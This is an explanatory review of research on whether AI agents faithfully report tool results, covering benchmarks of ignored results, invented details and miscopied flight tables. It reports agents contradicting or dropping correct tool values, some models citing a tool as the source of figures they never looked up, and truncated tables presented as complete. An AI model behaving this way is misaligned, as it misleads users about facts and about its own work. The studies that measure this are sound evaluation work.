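# Faithfulness of AI agents' final answers to their tool results

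## What counts as misreporting a correct tool result?

Without tools, a language model answers from what it learned in training. An agent is a language model that can also call external tools, such as a search engine, a database or a calculator, and use what they return in its answer. People ask agents for share prices, drug doses and statutes because the tools hold facts that the model lacks or knows only in an old version. But even when a tool returns the right data, the agent can still write something else in its final answer.

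### One turn of an agent

Suppose a user asks for the price of a company's shares. The model receives the question and a list of tools it may call. It responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool (here, a price lookup) and gives its arguments (the company's ticker symbol). Software outside the model runs the lookup and adds the output, called the tool result, to the model's input. The tool result gives a price of 212, but the model writes "The shares are trading at 187" in its final answer, the message the user reads.

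Nothing in this sequence forces the answer to agree with the tool result. The model generates the message word by word, instead of the software pasting in 212, and the tool result is only one part of an input that also holds the query and the instructions. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), a benchmark of tool-use failures, isolates this writing step. The model is first free to choose whether to call a tool. Once a mock tool has returned its value, the test setup blocks further calls, so the model can only write its answer.

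Most real tasks take more than one round. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for tracing an agent's error to the step that caused it, contains 693 runs with an average of 7.6 steps, where each step consists of a thought, an action and an observation. In a run of that length, a price returned at step two has to be carried correctly through about five more steps before anyone reads it.

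### Faithful answers and true answers

A final answer is faithful if it agrees with the tool results, and factually accurate if it agrees with the world. If a tool returns 212 as the price of some shares and the agent reports 187, the answer is unfaithful whatever the shares really cost. An answer can have either property without the other.

| | Answer matches the tool result (212) | Answer does not match it (187) |
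|---|---|---|
| Tool is right: the shares trade at 212 | Faithful and true | Unfaithful and false |
| Tool is wrong: the shares trade at 187 | Faithful and false | Unfaithful and true |

In the lower left cell, the agent faithfully reports the tool's result, but the user still gets a wrong number, for example because the price feed is stale. In *ParaAgent*, a method for training tool-using agents, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) instruct the language model that grades their agent's answers to accept this case as faithful. In the lower right cell, the agent disregards the tool and happens to be correct, perhaps because 187 was in its training data. The user can't tell that the agent didn't use the lookup.

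An answer can be unfaithful to a correct tool result even if everything it says is true. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) gives an example from student advising, where the reference material lists documents A and B as requirements for study in some country and the answer adds a plausible document C. The paper counts the addition as unfaithful because the references do not support it, so the answer would be unfaithful even if the country did require document C.

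A misreport is a final answer that contradicts, alters or misleadingly omits the content of a tool result. The upper right cell matters most in practice, because there the system had the correct value but did not report it correctly to the user, so better data would not have helped.

Researchers usually turn faithfulness into a number by splitting an answer into claims. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) sets out the simple version:

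F = (claims that the evidence supports) ÷ (all checkable claims)

An answer with four checkable claims, three of them supported, scores 0.75. The formula doesn't cover answers that make no claims, such as refusals. *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends reporting these separately and not giving them a perfect score, whereas the grader that Yue and colleagues use marks them as faithful. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a model must answer when its input contains the key information and abstain when it doesn't. An agent that declines to give a price when its input contains 212 fails this standard. Scores called "faithfulness" may therefore measure different behaviour.

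### The kinds of misreport

Suppose the lookup returns a fuller record, showing that class A shares closed at a provisional 212 US dollars and class B shares at 198. The user asked about the company's shares and had earlier mentioned a selling limit of 200 dollars for class A. An agent can misreport this record in at least five ways.

| Kind of misreport | Example of a final answer |
|---|---|
| Contradicted value | "Class A closed at 187 dollars." |
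| Altered field | "Class A closed at 212 euros." |
| Dropped row or qualifier | "The company's shares closed at 212 dollars." |
| Added detail | "Class A closed at 212 dollars, up 3% on the day." |
| Wrong inference | "Class A closed at 212 dollars, still below your limit." |

Contradicted values and altered fields are the easiest to catch, since a program can compare the answer with the record field by field. That comparison misses wrong inferences. *Replayable Financial Agents* gives the example of an account that may have exceeded a limit. An answer can name the right account and repeat both numbers correctly, but those details don't establish whether the balance is above or below the limit.

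Agents legitimately do more than repeat records, so not every detail they add counts as misreporting. The grader used by Yue and colleagues checks only claims that the answer presents as coming from the tools or as inferred from them. It ignores general advice, independent calculations and clearly labelled original content. An added "up 3% on the day" counts against the agent because it reads as part of the lookup, while a remark that share prices fluctuate does not.

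Definitions differ most on omissions. *MAM-AI* (2026), which tests a question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, counts contradictions and unsupported additions as unfaithful but excludes omissions and refusals, on the ground that an incomplete answer invents nothing. Yue and colleagues also exclude omissions. By contrast, *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the tool collection ToolUniverse, checks whether fields, records, qualifiers or alternatives were lost anywhere between the raw tool output and the agent's response. *HumaniBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, counts an omission only when it misrepresents the source.

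The *HumaniBench* rule seems the most workable. An agent can leave out every field the user didn't request and still be useful, but dropping the word "provisional" would turn a tentative figure into a firm one. However, the rule requires a judgement about what would mislead a particular user, which a program cannot make by matching fields. Studies that exclude omissions avoid that judgement but undercount misreports.

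Some misreports happen because the model misreads or misinterprets correct content that a tool returned. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 3,414 questions in Chinese law, has a separate category for such misreadings, "observation misuse". In one of its examples, the model takes a case date of 2018 for 2008. In another, the search tool returns five relevant statutes and the model reads only the first. In a third, the model relies on a summary snippet instead of the full text.

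Zhou and colleagues report no separate rate for observation misuse. The narrowest category they chart combines it with bad tool calls, and that combined rate was lower for LRAS, a family of models built for legal work, than for the three general and legal frameworks they compared it with. A broader category, which they call agent-procedural faults, also includes premature conclusions, broken logic and memory lapses. At least one of these faults occurred in 46.2% of runs for the best of 18 agent configurations and in 93.1% for the worst. These figures are only a loose upper bound on the rate of observation misuse. The benchmark is also hard by design, with its closed-ended questions limited to those that six models had failed on all four attempts. The grader reads the whole run, so it can flag a misread date that never reached the final answer.

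### Failures that produce the same wrong answer

A user who reads "The shares are trading at 187" when the true price is 212 cannot tell what went wrong. A misreport is one explanation among several:

- The agent skipped the tool and answered from memory, so there was no result to misreport.
- The tool failed and returned an error or an empty record, and the agent made up a price, a problem that *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studies in its own right.
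- The tool returned a wrong result, 187, and the agent passed it on faithfully.
- The agent formed the call badly, for instance with another company's ticker symbol, and then accurately relayed that company's price.

The right fix depends on the explanation. If the agent skipped the tool, the fix is to change when it decides to look things up. If the tool returned a wrong result, the fix is a better data feed. Neither would help an agent that had 212 in its input but wrote 187.

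Published classifications do not all put misreports in the same category. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) uses "hallucination" for any action that is unfaithful to the agent's instructions, history or current observations, which covers far more than the final answer. Liu and colleagues classify the misrepresentation of retrieved text in a summary under retrieval. Their "tool use" category covers only missing, unnecessary, conflicting or wrongly specified calls, so it does not include misreports.

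The same thing can happen with failure counts. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of bookkeeping tasks, classified 74 failures from the three best models it tested. It put none of them under tool use, although that category includes a label for misinterpreting a tool's output. Yet in 7 of the 74, the model derived a correct intermediate result and then dropped or contradicted it. Some of those results may have come from the model's own calculations, so not all 7 cases are necessarily misreports of tool results. They still suggest that finding no tool-use errors is weak evidence that an agent reports its results faithfully.

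### Why a score for task success hides the difference

Many benchmarks score an agent only on whether it completed the task, so a failing score does not show which of the explanations listed above applies. Soni criticizes existing tool-use benchmarks for this, since a model that never calls a needed tool can look the same as one that calls it and ignores the result. *ToolFailBench* therefore labels each response. Its labels include "result-ignore" for an answer that does not use the returned value and "output-fabrication" for one that adds structured details the tool did not return.

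An agent can also complete a task correctly and still misreport the result. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026), a benchmark for voice agents, measures task completion by comparing the final state of a database with the expected state. An agent that rebooks a flight correctly passes this check even if it tells the caller the wrong fee, so the benchmark scores faithfulness separately. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of agents that answer questions for businesses, similarly notes that a written answer may contain every expected value and still include unsupported claims.

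Zhou and colleagues found that, on questions with a fixed answer, an average of 37% of correct responses followed a run with at least one agent-procedural fault. The share ranged from 7% to 85% across models and frameworks, so a correct answer is much better evidence of a run without such faults for some agents than for others.

When a tool returns a wrong result, scoring agents on whether their answers are correct can reward them for ignoring the tool. Liu and colleagues classify a run as hallucinated only if its answer differs from the known correct answer. If a stale feed gives a price of 212 and the correct price is 187, their test would flag an agent that faithfully reports 212 and clear one that ignores the feed and writes 187. The test is reasonable for their purpose of finding the step that made an answer wrong, but it does not measure faithfulness.

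To identify a misreport, a grader must compare the final answer with the tool result. The grader in *APEX-Accounting* sees the task, the marking criterion and the final output, but not the record of the run. It can therefore judge whether the books are right, but it cannot tell whether a wrong figure came from a bad source or from a good source that the agent misreported.

Yue and colleagues use a fuller scheme, in which a grader checks separately whether the answer completes the task, whether its tool-based claims are faithful, and whether the tool results contained enough evidence. An answer that passes all three checks earns a reward of 1.5. When the evidence is sufficient, a faithful but incomplete answer earns 0.5, and one that misstates a result earns 0. The agent that wrote 187 would earn 0, while an agent that skipped the lookup and guessed would earn −0.5.

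These verdicts depend on the grading model's accuracy. On 100 runs that people had also labelled, the model agreed with the human verdict 89% of the time on task completion and 83% on faithfulness. Faithfulness appears to be somewhat harder to judge than task completion, at least for this model.

### Retrieved documents and knowledge conflicts

Much of the research on faithfulness comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents relevant to a question and adds them to the input of a model, which answers from them, often with citations. The search is a tool call and the documents are its result, so the definitions above apply. The comparison is harder, though, because checking a sentence against three pages of guidelines requires deciding what the guidelines imply, while checking 187 against 212 takes one line of code.

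RAG research also uses "faithfulness" to mean that a cited document actually caused the statement it accompanies. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) study this in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In their example, a model asked for Germany's capital may already know that it is Berlin, write "Berlin", and then attach a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct, but the model did not rely on it. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations had this defect. Similarly, an answer of 212 that the model would have given without the lookup is faithful in the sense that it agrees with the tool result, but a reader cannot tell from the transcript alone where the number came from.

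A model's stored belief is the answer it would give without the tool result, based on training or earlier reasoning. A knowledge conflict arises when this belief differs from the tool result, and the source of the number in the final answer then starts to matter. For example, the model may have learned last year's price of 187 in training, while the lookup returns 212. The final answer shows which one the model used.

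Soni builds 750 of the 1,000 tasks in *ToolFailBench* on this principle, with mock tool results that contradict a value the model has probably memorised. An answer that matches that value does not prove that the model recalled it from memory, and Soni uses "memorized prior" as a term of task design, without making a claim about the model's internals. A model can also misreport a result that contradicts nothing it has memorised, for example by turning 2018 into 2008. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) found that existing methods for keeping a model close to its retrieved documents reduced one type of error but increased the risk that the model would misinterpret them.

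## How often do models ignore a result in controlled tests?

An answer that matches the tool result may still have come from the model's memory. Researchers avoid this problem by having the tool return an invented value. Suppose a model's training data put a share price at about $180 and a mock lookup returns $247.83. An answer of $247.83 then almost certainly came from the tool, while an answer of $180 shows that the model did not use the tool's value.

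The method predates tool-using agents. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2021 that created such conflicts in question answering by replacing one entity with another. Soni applied the idea to agents in *ToolFailBench*, which appeared at a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026.

### The tasks and the scoring

Soni divided the benchmark's 1,000 tasks evenly among finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each task is a single question and answer. In 150 of the 200 tasks in each field, the user asks for a specific value, such as a company's price-to-earnings ratio, and the mock tool returns an invented one. The other 50 are controls, which ask for common knowledge. A model should answer those without a tool, so one that calls a tool for everything does badly on them.

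On these tasks the model first decides whether to call one of nine tools for the field, then writes its final answer with further calls blocked. It fails at the first step if it never looks up the value, and at the second if it has the value but doesn't use it.

A model that ignores a result in this test violates explicit instructions. The finance prompt states that "the tool return is ground truth" and tells the model to report it even if it contradicts what the model learned in training. The model must copy numbers exactly and may remark that a value looks odd, but only after reporting it.

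Each response receives one label. Result-ignore and output-fabrication apply only to answers written after a tool call. The other two labels for failures in tool use are tool-skip, when the model makes no valid call on a task that needs one, and unnecessary-tool-use, when it calls a tool on a control question.

The label is the majority vote of three raters. One is a rule classifier, a program that checks the record for a tool call and searches the answer for the expected value. The other two are language models. Qwen3.5-397B works through a decision tree, while GLM-4.7 picks out the relevant evidence in the record before choosing a label. If all three disagree, which happened in 1.5% of cases, the rule classifier's label is used.

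Soni added the judges because the program rejects faithful answers that word the value differently. The two judges together overruled the program in 8.4% of cases, which helped raise the average share of clean tool use from 71.05% to 75.02%. Since eight of the tested models belong to the Qwen family, Soni also checked whether the Qwen judge favoured them. It was about 6 points stricter than the GLM judge on both Qwen and non-Qwen models.

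### What the headline score contains

Soni's main score for the 19 models is the clean tool-use rate, the share of the 750 tool tasks on which a model called the right tool and used its result. Grok-4.3 scored highest at 86.33%, but its lead over the next two models was too small to rank the three reliably.

Grok-4.3 scored 86.33%, losing most of the other 13.67 points for skipping the tool (11.80% of tasks) rather than for misreporting its result. It ignored the result on 1.74% of tasks and added invented details on 0.13%.

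Even the 1.74% is not quite the rate a user would want to know, because Soni divides by all 750 tasks, including those on which the model never received a result. A model cannot ignore a result it doesn't have. To find how often a model ignores the results it does receive, the skipped tasks have to come out of the denominator:

ignored, once the tool was called = result-ignore rate ÷ (100 − tool-skip rate)

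This gives about 2.0% for Grok-4.3 (1.74 ÷ 88.20), 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (4.41 ÷ 84.36) and 38% for Llama-3.1-8B (30.43 ÷ 79.36). The table shows the same conversion for seven of the 19 models.

| Model | Clean tool use (%) | Skipped (%) | Ignored (%) | Added details (%) | Ignored, once the tool was called (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33 | 11.80 | 1.74 | 0.13 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.33 | 19.87 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.8 |
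| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28 | 15.64 | 4.41 | 0.67 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.14 | 14.17 | 5.48 | 1.20 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.28 | 28.53 | 5.11 | 1.08 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58 | 24.23 | 11.17 | 2.02 | 14.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32 | 20.64 | 30.43 | 1.61 | 38.3 |

The conversion slightly raises every model's result-ignore rate, but it makes the headline score look much less alarming. Grok-4.3 cleanly used about 98% of the results it received. The 19 models fell an average of 25 points short of a perfect score, and skipped tool calls accounted for 19 of those points. Only Llama-3.1-8B ignored results more often than it skipped the tool. The median model ignored 3.7% of the results it received.

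Models with similar headline scores can also differ widely in how often they ignore results. Qwen3.6-27B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini all score about 79%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored results about six times as often as Qwen3.6-27B, and GPT-5.4-Mini almost eight times as often. Qwen3.6-27B was the most faithful of the 19 models once it had a result, and it lost its points by not looking things up.

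The judges' instructions define "skipped" to include refusals and calls to the wrong tool as well as answers from memory, so the last column of the table is best read as the rate after a call to the expected tool. Two further models, which Soni left out of the ranking, made no working tool calls on these tasks. In several cases they still named a tool as their source and gave a plausible figure, which would have looked to users like the result of a lookup.

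Larger models ignored fewer results than smaller models in the same family. The converted rate fell from 38.3% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 to 14.7% for the 70-billion-parameter version, and from 7.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 2.5% for the 72-billion-parameter version. But the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 still had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so size explains only part of the difference. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) saw a similar effect of size when the tool was a trained classifier. Agreement with its output rose from 60% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 98% for the 7-billion-parameter version. They regard this as a problem because the agents adopted the classifier's output wholesale instead of weighing it.

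The two models that most often called tools unnecessarily also ignored the most results. These Llama-3.1 models called tools on 78% and 98% of the control questions, where none was needed, while none of the other 17 models did so on more than 1.61%.

### Finance and cybersecurity

The median result-ignore rate differed widely between fields, at 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni calculated these medians across 17 models, using only the rule classifier and leaving out the two Llama models. One possible reason for the difference is that finance tasks involve share prices, price-to-earnings ratios and market values, for which a model may already have a plausible figure to give instead of the tool result.

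Soni cautions against concluding that finance is inherently harder. The rate also depends on how easily the model can recall the competing value, and a different set of invented values might have produced a different gap.

A second reason for caution is that some of the 12.24% may be faithful answers in an unexpected format. The rule classifier misses paraphrases, and a large sum of money can be written in more ways than the identifier of a software flaw. The three raters also agreed least on finance. Still, the gap is wide enough that a developer of a financial assistant shouldn't assume that a model's average over five fields applies to share prices.

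### Weak points of the test

The result-ignore label is less reliable than the precision of the reported results implies. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. It was only 0.53 for result-ignore, compared with 0.78 for tool-skip, which raters can mostly identify directly from the record. Soni counters that raw agreement on result-ignore was 86% and that kappa tends to be low for rare labels.

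The point about kappa is fair, but rarity also means that a few disputed answers can change a model's rate considerably. Grok-4.3's 1.74% amounts to about 13 answers out of 750, and Qwen3.6-27B's 0.67% to five. By comparison, Grok-4.3's clean tool-use rate differs by 5.66 points between the rule classifier alone and the majority vote. A gap of a point or two between models is weak evidence that one is more faithful, but the gap between Grok-4.3 and Llama-3.1-8B is far too large for labelling errors of this size to explain. None of the agreement figures involves human raters, and Soni acknowledges that the two judges may share blind spots.

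The result-ignore label also mixes different behaviours, because the judges' instructions apply it to empty or generic answers as well as to answers that state a different value. A vague answer fails the user but doesn't tell them anything false. The label also misses some wrong values, because the Qwen judge checks for invented details first and files an answer with both faults under output-fabrication. Adding the two categories together includes these cases. By that combined measure, Grok-4.3 mishandled 2.1% of the results it received, Claude Sonnet 4.5 6.0% and Llama-3.1-8B 40.4%.

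Answering a single question from a single lookup is also an easy case. Soni notes that the test does not cover chains of tool calls or recovery from an earlier mistake, and the returned records are short enough that the right value is easy to find. But every tool task is designed so that the result conflicts with the answer the model would otherwise give. Many real lookups return something the model has no answer for, or something that matches its answer, and such results may be easier to report faithfully. The rates therefore can't be applied directly to agents in everyday use, where the real rates could be higher or lower.

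The most basic objection is that the mock price of 247.83 is "correct" only because Soni stipulated it. A model that knows the market well might have good reason to doubt the figure, but the benchmark would still mark it down for answering with the real price. This is acceptable for measuring faithfulness, and the prompt tells the model which source to follow. But a high score doesn't show that a model would do the right thing when a tool is wrong. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) treats much the same reliance on tool results as a fault. In its tests, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted planted search results in 49% to 59% of the cases where they received them.

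### Later tests

No one appears to have published a rerun of *ToolFailBench* on newer models. Several later studies measure what a model does after it receives a tool result, though none uses exactly the same design.

The closest study is *MemToC*, from August 2026, which addresses the objection about stipulated values. Varlamov and colleagues asked each model 542 factual questions without a tool, then asked again with a tool result known to be right or wrong. When the model's own answer was wrong and the tool's answer was actually true, four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters followed the tool 86.0% to 93.1% of the time. One larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did so 96% of the time.

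Two small models allow a rough comparison between *MemToC* and *ToolFailBench*. Qwen2.5-7B failed to follow a correct result in 8.2% of cases in *MemToC*, close to the 7.1% it ignored in *ToolFailBench*. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures are 6.9% and 38.3%. A side experiment by Varlamov and colleagues may explain this gap. When the set-up named the tool and guided the format of the call, Llama followed the result in 99% of cases. When it chose freely whether and how to call the tool, it followed the result in 33% of cases, because it often filled in the call incorrectly. *ToolFailBench* leaves that choice free, so some of the 38.3% may come from trouble with the tool interface. This can't explain all of it, since Soni's scheme should count an invalid call as a skip.

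Small changes in wording also affected the results. The *MemToC* prompt tells the model that it cannot call the tool again. When this sentence was removed, Llama-3.1-8B followed correct results 9.3 points less often, although the sentence is unrelated to the tool's reliability. The emphatic "ground truth" instruction in *ToolFailBench* could therefore matter too, and a deployed agent without such an instruction might ignore more results than the same model did in Soni's test.

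In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) used actual simulation results instead of invented values. Their agents ran PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water, and answered multiple-choice questions about its output. The researchers could rerun every simulation, so they knew whether an agent had produced the correct value, whether it had seen that value and whether it had answered with it. When the simulator's report appeared directly in the model's input, models that had seen the correct value answered with it in 99.0% of cases for GPT-5.4, 95.3% for GPT-5.2 and 94.4% for GPT-5.1.

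As in *ToolFailBench*, most of the errors arose before the model wrote its final answer. GPT-5.2 answered only 67.7% of the questions correctly under these conditions, mainly because its own simulations produced the right value for just 65.0% of the numeric questions.

The rates fell when the agents received a table of contents and had to open the report themselves. GPT-5.4 then used 89.0% of the correct values it saw, GPT-5.1 85.3% and GPT-5.2 82.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 98.0%. The GPT models often read a different file that gave the same number with more digits, and truncated it instead of rounding. One agent saw 2.75065 and chose 2.750, when the right option was 2.751. Zhang and colleagues thus show that a model can fail to use a correct value it has seen even when it remembers no conflicting figure.

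The same pattern appears when agents act on their results instead of reporting them. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as issuing a refund after checking the relevant records. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, completed 60.3% of the tasks that called for a single action. When it acted after gathering all the required evidence, it took the right action every time. Nine of the ten combinations of model and software took the right action in at least 93.2% of such cases. These numbers support the findings on final answers only indirectly, because an agent can refund the right amount and still tell the customer the wrong one.

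*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) also tested Claude Opus 5, but on a much smaller scale and with far less stable results. Bronder asked the model for the colour code assigned to a made-up item, with a tool result naming one of three codes, and allowed it to abstain. It gave the tool's code in 25 of 36 trials and abstained in the other 11, never contradicting the tool. Under Soni's scheme, those abstentions would probably count as ignored results.

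Bronder repeated part of the experiment four days later, using only trials in which the code was secretly wrong. The model gave the tool's code in 7 of 24 trials, down from 14 of 24 in the matching trials of the first run. With a different message layout, in which the records were announced in advance, it did so in 57 of 60. The model couldn't tell from its input which codes were wrong, so these figures measure how often it used a tool result at all. For one model on one simple task, that rate ranged from 29% to 95%.

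## Why are tables and long records copied wrongly?

The price lookups in *ToolFailBench* return short records, and a faithful answer only has to repeat one value from each. But a flight search can return a hundred rows, each with a flight number, times, a price and a cabin class. In many agents, the model has to copy out all of those rows before the user sees them.

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks the next token from that distribution. A departure time of 14:35 may take several steps. The model assigns much higher probabilities to tokens that continue a faithful copy, so most table cells are correct. But it can copy the time from the next row, shorten an airline's name or stop before the end of the list.

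An ordinary copy command either reproduces the data exactly or reports an error, but a model's copy has no such check. If the model writes 14:55 instead of 14:35, the error is easy to miss because both are valid times. Some systems force the output to fit a schema, which specifies the fields each record must have and their types. A schema catches a missing price or a word in place of a number, but it doesn't catch a valid time that is wrong.

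### Copying errors in a travel agent

In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Hoang measured these errors in a commercial travel agent. Hoang saved the results of real flight searches from the data services SerpAPI and Seats.aero, so every trial had a fixed correct answer. The model received a list of flights and a standing instruction to present it, but not the traveller's question. Since the model had nothing to select or calculate, any differences between its table and the list were copying errors.

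The study ran 50 queries in each of four conditions, for 200 trials in total. In three conditions, the model wrote the table itself, either in Markdown (text with simple formatting marks), as a block of JSON (a common format for structured data), or through a built-in schema feature called `response_schema`. In the fourth, software sent the flight data straight to the user's screen.

Field fidelity, the share of data fields in an answer that match the tool result, averaged 0.87 to 0.89 for the three formats that the model wrote. Errors included wrong times, abbreviated names and missing rows. The three averages were indistinguishable, so enforcing a schema did not make the values more accurate.

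Hoang found that the formats differed only on the largest results. In some cases the table was silently truncated, and the answer misstated how complete it was. In others, the connection dropped every time because the response exceeded its streaming budget. Only `response_schema` got through the large results, but it took 1.5 times as long. For a traveller, a dropped connection is probably less harmful than a truncated table because it is visible.

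### From wrong cells to wrong rows

A traveller needs a whole row to be right, because a correct price is little use beside the wrong departure time. Suppose that each row has five fields and each field has a 12% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that a row is entirely right is

0.88⁵ ≈ 0.53

Almost half of the rows would then contain an error, and a ten-row table would be entirely right about once in 600 attempts.

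Errors may well not be independent, and the share of fully correct rows depends heavily on how the errors are spread across rows. At the same error rate per cell, 88% of rows are right if every bad row is wrong in all five fields, but only 40% are right if no row has more than one error.

There are at least two reasons to expect clustering. The first is the way Hoang scores tables. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, November 2026), a follow-up, scores a table zero if it has the wrong number of rows, however many of its cells are right, and attributes this rule to the first study. One dropped row can therefore make every cell in a table count as corrupt. In the extreme case, 12% of the tables could have lost a row while the rest were perfect. The 11% to 13% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often the model wrote a wrong value.

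The second reason is that models reuse their own mistakes. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that models that had misread a table once often repeated the error, relying on their own earlier text instead of the table. Hoang's follow-up found a similar pattern in conversations where the model had to rewrite the table at each turn. The model failed on 71.9% of turns that followed a failure and on 31.4% of turns that followed a correct answer. Part of that gap may arise because large tables are hard at every turn. Hoang traced the rows and estimated that at most 30% of the traceable failures came from an earlier faulty table.

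### What happens as tables grow

The follow-up compares two versions of a travel agent that searches for flights travellers can book with loyalty points. The agent was built by AwardWise, the company where Hoang works. In one version, the full list of flights enters the model's input, and the model writes out a new table whenever the user narrows the search. In the version that AwardWise deploys, software stores the list, and the model only translates the user's request into filter settings. A program then applies the filters and displays the matching rows.

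To isolate the effect of size, Hoang gave the agent only the first rows of the search results for each of six routes and asked for afternoon departures. An answer counted as correct only if it had the right number of rows and every compared field matched. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 18 runs at each size.

| Rows supplied | Model writes the table: correct answers | Program filters the rows: correct answers |
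|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 100% |
| 10 | 72% | 100% |
| 25 | 44% | 100% |
| 50 | 39% | 100% |
| 100 | 6% | 100% |

The length of the conversation mattered much less. A separate test independently varied the table's size and its position in the conversation. Accuracy on the first table fell from 92% to 33% to 0% as the table grew from about 10 rows to more than 170, while position had no detectable effect.

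These scores are strict, and they reflect selection as well as copying, because the model had to decide which flights left in the afternoon. In the main test of 24 conversations, the model got 45.7% of turns entirely right when it wrote the table, and 92.3% when the program filtered the rows. When Hoang gave partial credit, counting only the matching fields in rows that appeared in both tables, the scores rose to 82.7% and 98.2%.

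Most errors came from choosing the wrong rows or dropping rows, not from altering values. Hoang examined 99 failed answers from the tests of table size and found that in 96 of them the model had copied real rows almost perfectly but shown the wrong set of rows. In one conversation, the model showed 55 of 74 flights. When the user then asked for the afternoon departures, it worked from its own shortened table and returned 45 rows, when the correct answer had 11. Corrupted flight numbers, such as BR68 for BR62, appeared in only 25 of 943 tables. A missing flight is also harder for the user to notice than a garbled one, because nothing on the screen shows that it was left out.

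Other models failed in different ways on the same 24 conversations.

| Model | Model writes the table (% of turns correct) | Program filters the rows (% of turns correct) | Typical fault when the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0 | 92.6 | Large tables lose rows |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.7 | 92.3 | Real rows, wrong selection |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.1 | 82.9 | No table at all |
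| GPT-4o-mini | 17.4 | 67.0 | Broken or incomplete JSON |

In 29 runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the correct number of flights in its summary and left out the table. These answers score zero, but they mislead the user less than a plausible table with 19 rows missing would.

None of these four models is close to the current frontier, and the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much better than the others on large tables. In a similar test, it made no errors on tables of up to 25 rows and answered correctly in half of its runs at 198 rows. Newer models may therefore handle tables that these four got wrong. The study doesn't show whether the problem disappears in newer models or only starts at larger table sizes.

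### Long inputs and similar rows

Input length alone is a poor explanation for these copying errors. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted invented facts into Balzac's novels and asked models to repeat them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 6% on tables of 100 rows, repeated 99% of the facts correctly from an input of a million tokens. Each fact was distinctive and the answer was short, whereas the rows of a flight table resemble their neighbours and the model has to reproduce dozens of them.

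Length mattered for some models. With their inputs filled to the maximum, Deepseek-v3.2-chat also repeated 99% of the facts, but ChatGPT-5-mini repeated 89% and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 68%. Telling ChatGPT-5-mini not to make anything up, a common precaution, raised its score for avoiding invented answers from 73% to 90% but lowered its extraction of facts that were in the text from 89% to 72%. Such an instruction may therefore lead a model to invent fewer answers but wrongly claim more often that data is missing.

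Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also scattered ten facts through the text. ChatGPT-5-mini found all ten when most were near the beginning and end, and none when most were around the middle. The researchers attribute such failures to the scattering itself. But this comparison doesn't show whether scattering or position was the cause, because the position of the facts changed too, and they used only one quiz for each arrangement.

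Similar rows can cause errors even when a table is not especially long. Yang and colleagues tested nine small and mid-sized models on questions about tables and found that between 5.7% and 46.5% of responses cited a cell incorrectly, omitted required information, or both. For Qwen3-8B the rate was 14.0%, and it fell only to 12.5% when the prompt told the model not to omit or miscite anything.

The grader also counted mistakes in the model's reasoning, so these rates don't measure how often the model misreported results to users. The final answer was still correct in 47% of the faulty Qwen3-8B responses. The grader was a language model that agreed with manual inspection about 93% of the time.

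Tool results are also hard to copy accurately because they often arrive as nested JSON, with records inside other records. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on real responses from services such as hotel booking, car rental and company filings. When the responses were lengthened from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens by adding records, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by 7% and Mistral-large's by 91%. At 80,000 tokens, models did better when the relevant record was near the end, and moving it changed accuracy by 5% for GPT-4o and 75% for Mistral-large.

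However, misread tool results may not be the main reason agents fail. Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues (2026) present *FAMA*, a method for diagnosing failed agents and assigning them helpers. One of its four classes of failure is "Incorrect Retrieval from Complex Tool Outputs". They tested four Qwen models of 4 to 72 billion parameters on simulated customer service, and found that breaking the company's rules and misinterpreting the conversation were more prominent problems than misreading tool output. The helpers *FAMA* most often recommended were a memory of earlier requests and an agent that restates the rules. For Qwen3-14B, three other combinations that included a helper to reformulate tool output did worse than the recommended one.

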